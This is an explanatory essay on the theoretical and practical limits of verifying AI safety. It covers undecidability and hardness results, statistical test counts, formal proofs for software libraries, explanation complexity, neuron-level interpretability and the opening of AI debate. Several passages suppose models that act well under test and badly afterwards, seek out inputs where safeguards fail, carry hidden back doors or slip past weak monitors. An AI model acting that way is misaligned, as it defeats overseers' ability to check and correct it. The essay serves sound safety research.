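Rice's theorem, from 1953, follows from Turing's result about stopping. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever leaks a password. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P in isolation, throws away its output and then leaks the password. The new program leaks the password exactly when P stops, so the checker could also tell which programs stop, contradicting Turing's result. A similar argument works for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

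The theorem assumes one checker for every program, and it covers only what a program does, not how its code is written. A checker can easily tell whether a program has more than 100 lines or contains an instruction that opens a network connection, and a developer can impose rules about such features.

Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b possible states, so if it runs for longer than 2^b steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker can therefore settle any question about the machine's response to a given input by running it for that long. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, b is about 137 billion, so the check would take far too long in practice, but it is possible in principle. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that deployed language models are also finite, because they have finite numerical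 precision and can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that a checker can in principle determine whether any one finite system is safe, but argues that this doesn't help because a guarantee has to hold for whatever finite configuration the system turns itself into next. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. This rules out a single method of certifying safety across all finite systems, but a developer about to release one model on known hardware doesn't need such a method.

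Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar division between unlimited and limited time. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no procedure can tell, for every agent, whether it will ever do something catastrophic over an unlimited future. But for any fixed number of steps, a randomised check can run in polynomial time. Such a check presumably has to tolerate rare failures. If it could rule out even one bad input among 2^m, it would also solve coNP-complete problems efficiently, which would be almost as surprising as P = NP.

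### Exact checks on finite networks

Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that deciding whether a model is safe on all 2^m possible m-bit inputs is coNP-complete. For any logical formula with m variables, one can build a model that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The model is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true at every setting of its variables, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. Agarwal relies on a related 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output either a weighted sum or zero.

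These proofs show that no polynomial-time checker exists if P ≠ NP, models can implement any formula, and the checker must be right about every model. A developer can avoid the last condition, because they need to certify only one model and may choose one that is easy to check. Exact solvers for networks take exponential time in the worst case, but Agarwal considers them practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers.

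### Does the hardness survive a tolerance?

Few developers need perfection, so the more important question is whether checking stays hard when a few failures are allowed. Yao argues that it does, because society will demand failure rates of 10⁻⁹ or lower as AI becomes more capable and its failures do more damage, and verifying such a rate is intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

Yao's proof doesn't support this. If the formula is false at even one setting, the model fails on at least one input in 2^m. A tolerance below 2^(−m) therefore allows no failures, so the "tolerant" check is the same as the exact one. Yao states this condition in the theorem but drops it when discussing 10⁻⁹.

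| Input length | Smallest possible non-zero failure rate | Does the proof cover ε = 10⁻⁹? | Time to try every input, at a million a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes | 1 second |
| 29 bits | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Yes | 9 minutes |
| 30 bits | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | No | 36,000 years |
| 8,000 bits (1,000 characters) | about 10⁻²⁴⁰⁸ | No | more than 10²³⁹⁴ years |

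For a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the proof works only up to 29 bits, which is less than four characters of text. A computer can try every input of that length in nine minutes. Yao also has the dependence on complexity backwards, since the proof no longer covers a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ when inputs are longer. coNP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with input length, so a proof that stops at 29 bits doesn't establish hardness for this tolerance.

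A different construction makes an exact failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹ hard to check. Suppose the model fails on a fixed block of inputs that uses up the whole allowance, and also on any input outside the block that makes the formula false. A single such input outside the block puts the model over the limit, so the checker again has to solve the coNP-complete problem. This is necessary only because the checker must distinguish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from one that is higher by 2^(−m), a difference too small to matter in practice. If it only has to distinguish rates below ε/2 from rates above ε, a few dozen times 1/ε random tests are enough, however long the inputs are. The sharp division is therefore between exact and tolerant verification, and within tolerant verification the number of tests needed rises smoothly as the tolerance falls.

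### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were above ε, the probability of this would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about e^(−εn). With n of about 3/ε, that probability is at most 5%, so a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 7/ε tests, a little over twice as many, whereas lowering ε tenfold takes ten times as many.

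| Tolerance | Clean tests needed | Running time at 1,000 decisions a second | Review time at two hours a test, with 20,000 reviewer-hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 300 | 0.3 seconds | 11 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 50 minutes | 300 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 35 days | 300,000 years |

Judging whether each result was acceptable takes more work than running the model, unless a program can do the judging. The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every failure. Using the reviewers from the earlier illustration, who miss 82% of harmful changes in two hours, raises the number of tests to about 17/ε.

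Yao gives a similar bound, that learning about a disaster of probability p takes more than 1/p real-world samples, and calls the required data a logical contradiction. For failures that developers can reproduce in a test, the bound only means that they need to run more tests. Yao's claim is more convincing for disasters that nobody can stage, such as a new pandemic, because developers have to rely on simulations that may leave out important factors.

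Even a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per decision can be too high. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days at that rate, or 31 times a year. To promise at most one failure per century, a developer would need, under the 3/ε rule, three centuries of failure-free operation at the same speed, or less than four months with a thousand copies running in parallel. This calculation does not identify a point where assurance becomes impossible.

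### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The 3/ε rule assumes that real inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a back door opens at only one of the 2⁶⁰ settings of 60 switches. Three billion random tests have about one chance in 380 million of finding that setting. The failure rate on random settings is far below 10⁻⁹, but an attacker who knows the setting needs only one try. Yao proves more generally that for any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and fails on an input outside the set.

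Yao uses this to answer the objection that worst-case hardness often matters little in practice. Highly capable systems are powerful optimisers, so if their goals conflict with people's, they will look for the rare cases where safeguards fail. They may also behave well during tests and badly afterwards. In Yao's view, every deployment of such a system is in effect a worst case.

The reply is a good reason not to rely on random tests of a system that may be working against its overseers, but it doesn't rescue the hardness argument. An adversary forces the developer to consider the worst input, but the coNP proof also needs the worst model, one built so that its safety depends on a hard formula. A developer who can refuse models that are too hard to check doesn't have to certify that worst model. Yao lists this among the remaining options, describing it as limiting capability to a level where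 verification stays feasible. However, the models that are easy to check may be much less useful. Cryptographic results also rule out some efficient tests, under standard assumptions.

### Are safe models vanishingly rare?

Yao also argues that developers could never find a safe model. A model's parameters define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims that the safe models have measure zero in this space, like a line drawn on a square, so a model chosen at random is safe with probability zero.

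As evidence, Yao offers a sample of 50,000 random linear policies, of which 186 (0.372%) had a failure probability below 0.01. If the safe policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero. The sample therefore contradicts the claim it is supposed to support, and shows that policies this safe are uncommon in one simple family.

The proof has a gap at the same point. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters, and calls a model safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then asserts that an arbitrarily small change can bring any safe model's margin below ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a model's margin is 0.02. By continuity, every sufficiently small change leaves the margin above 0.01, so the model lies in a small ball of safe models, which has positive volume. A further theorem is meant to extend the result from ε = 0 to every tolerance. It relies on the assumption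 that all models with a failure rate of at most ε also meet a stricter limit, but only the converse is true in general.

Even if safe models were as rare as Yao claims, their rarity would prove little about whether training can find one. In one calculation, Yao supposes that only one of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits is safe, so a random function is almost certainly unsafe. But almost no random choice of parameters produces a network that can translate French, and training still finds such networks. It is harder to specify what training should aim for.

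### Agarwal: two properties out of three

Agarwal argues that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once, but that any two of these properties are attainable together. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned model, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Completeness here includes generality, because the certificate has to cover every possible input.

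| Properties kept | Method | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soundness and completeness | Exact solvers | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Soundness and tractability | Guaranteed bounds on a limited region of inputs | No certificate outside the region |
| Completeness and tractability | A pass mark on a substitute measure, such as a reward score | Some misaligned models pass |

Agarwal puts all current evaluations of AI models in the last row, including benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

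The argument has two parts. The first is the barrier already described, that for finite networks a checker that is both sound and complete can't be tractable unless P = NP. The second is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete, because it tries only finitely many inputs and a misaligned model could behave identically to an aligned one on all of them. Agarwal presents the second as an independent barrier that would remain even if P equalled NP.

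That holds only if the checker can only query the model. In Agarwal's example, a model takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a cut-off θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Models with cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so no other query can tell them apart. But a checker that can read θ can compare it with 0.05 directly. Even a checker limited to queries could try 0.05, the number in the requirement. Agarwal proves that after n queries, a sound checker can wrongly reject aligned models over an interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). That result requires the boundary between aligned and misaligned to be set after the checker has chosen its queries.

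The second barrier applies to an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model and does not know where to look. A developer who has the weights faces only the first, at least for finite networks.

Agarwal also ran an experiment with interval bound propagation, a sound and fast method. It starts with the range of each input, computes a range certain to contain each unit's output, and passes these ranges to the next layer. The final range is often too wide because the method ignores how the units' outputs are related. For example, if x lies between 0.5 and 1, the method gives x − x a range from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true value is always 0.

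Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 on the square where both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002. Agarwal treats this as confirmation of the theorem. But 32 hidden units divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each, so an exact check would take a fraction of a second. The method failed because its bounds were loose, or perhaps because the network does output less than 0.5 somewhere in the square, since it was only 95% accurate.

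The experiment is better evidence for a gradual trade-off. Cutting the region into smaller boxes tightens the bounds but takes more computation. Halving the range of each input produces four boxes when there are two inputs and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes when there are a thousand.

Agarwal recommends that anyone claiming a model is safe state which of the three properties the claim gives up, which inputs and error rate it covers, and what it doesn't cover. This advice doesn't depend on the disputed part of the theorem.

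### Gumbau Mezquita: safety and generality

A safety certificate for a model may not apply after the model rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that the rule makes some safe programs unsafe. The paper proves that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will keep its safety status after the next change. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this new property.

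The paper then draws a stronger conclusion, which it calls the Safety–Generality Dichotomy. A system can have a lasting safety certificate only if it has stopped changing what it computes, and such a system is no longer general.

This doesn't follow from the theorem, which again concerns all programs at once. Suppose an agent rewrites its planning code every night, but each of its actions must pass through a fixed filter that it can't edit and that blocks connections to unknown servers. A proof about the filter covers every future version of the agent. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such filters as "shielding" and counts them as a sacrifice of generality. But the sacrifice is a matter of degree, because a filter can forbid a great deal or very little.

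The other containment methods in the paper also have a price:

- An agent that must attach a safety proof to each action can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.
- An agent that must stop for a new check after every change loses time.
- An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't take account of long-term consequences.
- An agent cut off from networks and equipment can do less.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks that supervision by other AI systems fails altogether, because a supervisor weaker than the agent has blind spots and an equally capable one is as hard to certify as the agent. The same problem then applies to the supervisor's own supervisor. Proof-checking can avoid this dilemma, because a small, simple program can check a proof that only a much more capable system could have found.

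### Nayebi: agreeing on what counts as safe

All of these results take the definition of safety as given. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication people and AI systems need before they agree on a definition. The setup has N agents, M objectives, and at most D possible states of the world for each objective. An objective assigns every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

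Nayebi's procedure takes at most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, up to a constant factor, for M objectives, N agents and D states. With one objective and two agents, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so D is the larger term once there are more than 10,000 states. A program with 60 switches has 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. The bound depends on D because the agents are allowed to start with different beliefs. Aaronson had shown that two agents with the same initial beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this example, however many states there are.

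*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also gives lower bounds, which Nayebi presents as limits that no amount of computing power can remove. In the worst case, the communication needed grows in proportion to M and to N². In a summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi considers the number of objectives the more serious limit. The growth in N can be made linear because AI systems only have to agree with people, not with each other. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the communication needed also grows in proportion to D. For agents with limited computing power, it can grow exponentially in D if they have to agree about rare events.

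Under these bounds, agreement becomes harder as the number of objectives or agents grows, but there is no number at which it suddenly becomes impossible. The bounds become too large to be practical mainly because D doubles with every additional switch. They also describe the worst case, and many useful rules are much simpler. For example, the rule "Never contact an unknown server" covers any number of states in one sentence.

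Nayebi concludes that, because limited agents will always miss some rare, harmful states, overseers should concentrate on the parts of the state space where failures matter most. They should also keep the list of objectives short, which Nayebi thinks is realistic for a coding agent.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published proofs that cover every input up to a fixed size. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code for 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. Fuzz testing feeds a library a stream of generated inputs and looks for crashes.

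The project turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements about all inputs, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs cover 239 test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They establish that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check built into the code).

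An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so each proof covers roughly 2 to the power of 500 million inputs, with a tolerance of zero. No amount of random testing could do this. The guarantee holds for every input in the range, including those an attacker chooses.

None of the three barriers rules out these proofs. Rice's theorem and coNP-hardness rule out a fast method that works for every program, but these proofs concern 123 particular libraries, written by people who wanted them to work. The 3/ε rule applies to testers who only observe outputs, whereas a proof uses the code. Claude could also repair a library when a proof failed, and making a program provably safe can be much easier than deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes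 for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

The proofs are long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. No reviewer could read 180 million lines, but the proof checker Rocq verifies them mechanically. Anthropic says that work of this kind used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. The theorems about worst-case difficulty have not changed, so the work became more practical because proofs became easier to find.

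The guarantees don't cover larger inputs or other ways of calling the libraries, and they assume that a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux matches the real machine. Some of these limits are already easing. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

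Specification is a harder limit to overcome. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to choosing the right model and stating the right requirement. (Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work.) Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use the term for very different guarantees.

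The 4,000-line code change could come with a valid proof that it never crashes and still contain a working back door. A developer can also ask the agent to prove that the program never contacts an unknown server, but nobody can yet write "not harmful" as a formal requirement. To prove something about the agent's own neural network, researchers would first have to work out what its parts do. Programmers divide a library into functions with stated purposes, which people can verify one at a time, but training doesn't label the parts of a network this way.

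## Explaining what a model does

Nobody can yet write "not harmful" as a formal requirement, but a reviewer can ask why a model reached a verdict. Computer scientists have precisely defined several kinds of answer to that question and worked out how long each takes to compute. Small changes in the definition often turn an easy problem into a hard one. The length an explanation needs and the share of the model's behaviour it accounts for vary more gradually.

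### Two kinds of explanation

Suppose a judge flags a code change if it touches network code and either comes from an outside contributor or skips its tests. A new change has all three features, so the judge flags it.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the verdict, whatever values the other features take. Network code together with an outside contributor is one sufficient reason, and network code together with skipped tests is another. No single feature guarantees the verdict, so these pairs are the smallest sufficient reasons.

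Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a verdict among the features. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies them to machine learning. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each. If we start from a change with none of the three features, adding network code triggers the flag in the four of six orders where it isn't added first. Its score is therefore 2/3, and the other two features get 1/6 each.

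The scores depend on which values replace the features not yet added. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three variants. Baseline SHAP takes the missing values from one reference case, as in the example above. Interventional SHAP draws them from a distribution, ignoring any connection with the features already added. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match those features.

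Suppose the judge ignores tests and flags any change to network code by an outside contributor. Half of all changes touch network code and, independently, half come from outsiders. Outsiders always skip their tests, and employees never do. For an outsider's change to network code, interventional SHAP gives 3/8 to the network code, 3/8 to the outside contributor and nothing to the skipped tests. Conditional SHAP gives them 5/12, 1/6 and 1/6, respectively. It credits the skipped tests because only outsiders skip them, although the judge ignores them. Interventional SHAP is therefore the better choice for a reviewer who wants to know what the judge uses.

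### Where explanations become hard to compute

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets of features, but the structure of some models makes it unnecessary to check them all. A decision tree produces its output through a series of simple questions, and a tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. The table shows how changing one part of a problem can make it hard. The SHAP results come from Marzouk and colleagues, and the others appear in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026), which also reviews earlier work.

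| What changes | Polynomial time | NP-hard or harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Interventional SHAP for a decision tree | Interventional SHAP for a neural network |
| SHAP variant | Interventional SHAP for a tree, using a dataset | Conditional SHAP for a tree, using a dataset |
| Distribution | Conditional SHAP for a tree with independent features | Conditional SHAP for a tree, using a dataset |
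| Output | Interventional SHAP for an ensemble that outputs a number | Interventional SHAP for an ensemble that outputs a class |
| Size | A sufficient reason for a tree's verdict with no unnecessary features | The smallest sufficient reason for a tree's verdict |
| Certainty | A reason with no unnecessary features that guarantees a tree's verdict | A reason with no unnecessary features that gives the verdict with a stated probability |

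The difficulty of computing SHAP values for an additive model depends on the type of output. An additive model gives each feature its own score and adds the scores up. If the output is the total, a feature's SHAP value is its score minus its average score, assuming that the features are independent. If the output is a class, such as "flag when the total exceeds 3,000", computing the SHAP value requires counting the combinations of other features that bring the total close enough to the limit for this feature to change the class. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, prove that this computation is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, even when each feature has only a few possible values.

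This problem is hard only if the scores have many digits. Suppose each of 60 switches adds a whole number of points between 0 and 100. No total exceeds 6,000, so a program can go through the switches one by one, counting the combinations that reach each total. This covers all 2⁶⁰ combinations in under a million steps. If the scores are so precise that almost every combination has its own total, this method no longer saves time.

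### When a looser standard makes the task harder

The table's last row is surprising because tolerating errors made certification easier. When the verdict must be guaranteed, a simple method works. It starts with all the features fixed and drops them one at a time for as long as the guarantee holds. For a tree, checking the guarantee only requires looking for an end point with the opposite verdict that fits the remaining features. Once no single feature can be dropped, no group can be dropped either, because fixing fewer features never strengthens a guarantee.

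Probabilities don't behave this way. Suppose a judge flags a change unless exactly two of three switches are on, and the change under review has all three on. The reviewer wants an explanation that lists enough of the switches for the judge to give the same verdict at least 60% of the time when coin tosses set the rest. Dropping any one switch from the full list lowers the probability from 100% to 50%, so the method keeps all three. But the judge flags five of the eight possible settings, or 62.5%, so an explanation that lists no switches would also meet the standard.

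Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method avoids this problem for every tree, even when the features are independent. The simple method still produces a valid explanation, but it may be longer than necessary. SHAP values are also harder to compute exactly than to approximate. For a judge that outputs 0 or 1, averaging a feature's effect over 10,000 random orders of adding the features estimates its baseline or interventional SHAP value with a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. Conditional SHAP values are harder to estimate because few past cases may match the features already added.

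In the unifying paper, Bassan and colleagues show that the simple method works again if the explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. They average the probability over all inputs, and this average never falls when the explanation includes more features. For the judge with three switches, the average is 53% when the explanation includes no switches, 56% with one, 62.5% with two and 100% with three. The task therefore takes polynomial time for trees with independent features. It also takes polynomial time for any model on a fixed dataset, including neural networks, because the program only has to run the model on that dataset. However, a reviewer usually wants to know why the judge flagged one change, and a dataset of past changes may not contain the trick a new agent is using.

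Researchers have classified many combinations of model, distribution and explanation, but they have not proved a dichotomy theorem, which would show that every combination is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-hard.

### Rao: length against error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, asks how long an explanation has to be, rather than how long it takes to find. An explanation here is a simpler function that approximates the model, and its length is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that an exact explanation can't be much shorter than the model, because a shorter program that gave the same output on every input would itself be a shorter description of the model.

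The theorem is close to true by definition, and it concerns the shortest program that reproduces the model's behaviour, not the stored weights. If a network with a billion weights always returned the larger of two numbers, one line would explain it exactly. The theorem therefore sets no minimum length for explaining any particular network, and no general method can calculate a network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of that shortest program.

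For approximate explanations, Rao considers functions whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. One way to explain such a function is to divide the space of inputs into small boxes and store one output for each. Halving the allowed error halves the width of the boxes, which multiplies their number by four if there are two inputs and by about a thousand if there are ten. This argument is sound, but it only shows that an explanation with that many boxes is enough.

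Rao also claims that, for every function of this kind, the error of a short explanation can't fall below a certain limit. A constant function is a counterexample, since a single stored number explains it exactly. Even if the formula were correct, it would not support Rao's conclusion about dimension, because it requires the explanation's length to grow only in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially. However, one can prove by counting that some functions need exponentially long explanations, because there are far more clearly different functions than short programs.

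Several other proofs have problems too:

- Rao claims that for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, any explanation noticeably shorter than 2ⁿ bits is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But an explanation could store the answers to 60% of the inputs and give the more common answer for the rest, which makes it wrong on at most 20%. Rao's proof works only up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits.
- Rao proves that extra length eventually brings diminishing returns. This is trivially true once the explanation is as long as the model's shortest program, since the error is then zero. The theorem gives no information about shorter explanations.
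- Rao argues that explanations of a model's behaviour near one input can be very short. When the neighbourhood is too large for a single stored value, the proof divides it into pieces but doesn't count the space needed for their values.

The trade-off is real, since allowing a longer explanation never increases the smallest possible error, but how quickly the error falls depends on the model. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. However, the theorem about exact explanations guarantees only that at least one answer will be wrong. With 60 switches, one wrong answer among 2⁶⁰ settings is negligible on average, although that setting could be the one that opens a back door.

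Length is also a poor measure of human understanding. An encryption program may be a few dozen lines long, and a reviewer can read all of it without being able to predict its output. The shortest program may also take an impractically long time to run. A good explanation for people often includes repetition and examples, which make it longer. How much detail it needs depends on the reader. "It sorts the list" is enough for a programmer but not for somebody who has never heard of sorting.

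### Compact proofs

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to prove something about the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this approach because it measures both accuracy and simplicity. An accurate explanation should allow a proof that the model performs well, and a simple one should keep the proof short.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to explain the behavior of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers examined the weights and found that the models give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, with little effect from the order of the numbers, and then copy whatever they attend to.

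The researchers turned this understanding into proofs of a minimum accuracy. The average results were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate parts of the model and the irrelevance of order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

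The 34-million-operation proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and the guarantee falls by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. In the last two rows, the refinement doubles the guarantee while the proof stays about the same length. Understanding is therefore a matter of degree here, and a researcher can use it to get either a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

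The guarantees fall because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model has 100 parts, and each has an unexplained effect on the output of up to 0.01 in either direction. If these effects are independent, they mostly cancel out and typically add up to 0.1 or less. But if a proof can't rule out that they all point the same way, it has to allow for a total of 1.0. Gross and colleagues consider this accumulation of unexplained errors a key obstacle for the method. The problem would probably be much worse for a language model, where there are far more parts and no simple definition of a correct answer.

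### What individual neurons do

Explaining a large model is easier if its parts have recognisable jobs. These parts are usually neurons, which each combine many inputs into one number, called an activation. For years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons were a poor place to start, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained separate networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to untangle the concepts.

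In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of this untangling is unnecessary. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata found that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some jobs that look unrelated are connected. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

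In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed since then, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure progress on a single scale. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job.

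Other researchers have found support for using neurons:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which Anthropic published, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output has one meaning.
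- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested whether written descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. A model given a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

That last test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom related to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

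On the other side, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found a dead salmon apparently responding to social situations. A convincing description of a neuron is therefore weak evidence unless it also predicts what the neuron does.

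### Does 90% of neurons mean 90% understood?

The share of understood neurons rises gradually, but it is an imperfect measure of how explainable a model is because it counts every neuron equally. If 97% of the neurons in a million-neuron model are understood, the remaining 30,000 could still be important.

The share of activations needed also doesn't show how many there are to read. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised parts of one model raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the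 largest model has 36 times as many neurons. If a 4,000-line code change contains 40,000 tokens, a full account of how the largest model read it would involve more than 11 billion activations, which nobody could check without help from other AI systems.

Average loss is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Suppose a back door affects one token in a million, and removing the neurons behind it adds 10 to the loss on that token. The average loss then rises by only 0.00001, too little to notice, so the weak activations that researchers discard could include the ones that matter most to an overseer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was meant to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, which may appear only on inputs unlike those in the researchers' dataset.

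Even if every neuron had a clear job, the way neurons work together could still hide a danger. One neuron might detect a certain date, another might detect requests for code, and a third might insert a security flaw only when the first two are active. A reviewer could describe the first two correctly and still miss the danger. Similarly, a program can contain a back door even when every line is readable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concepts a model is ready to put into words rest on a much larger amount of automatic processing, which is another reason for caution.

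A more useful measure would be how often an explanation lets an auditor find deliberately hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap have begun to test this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with extra training. They also report that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. However, the neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

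## Debate with an ideal judge

An auditor who doesn't know where to find a model's hidden behaviour could ask a second AI system to point to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making this a contest in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides between them. In theory, this lets the judge settle much harder questions than checking a written proof would, while reading very little of the debate.

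### The protocol

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each state an answer to a question. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge then names the winner. The game is zero-sum. Developers would train the debaters by having them play against each other, as programs have done to learn Go. After training, users could take a debater's first answer without holding the debate.

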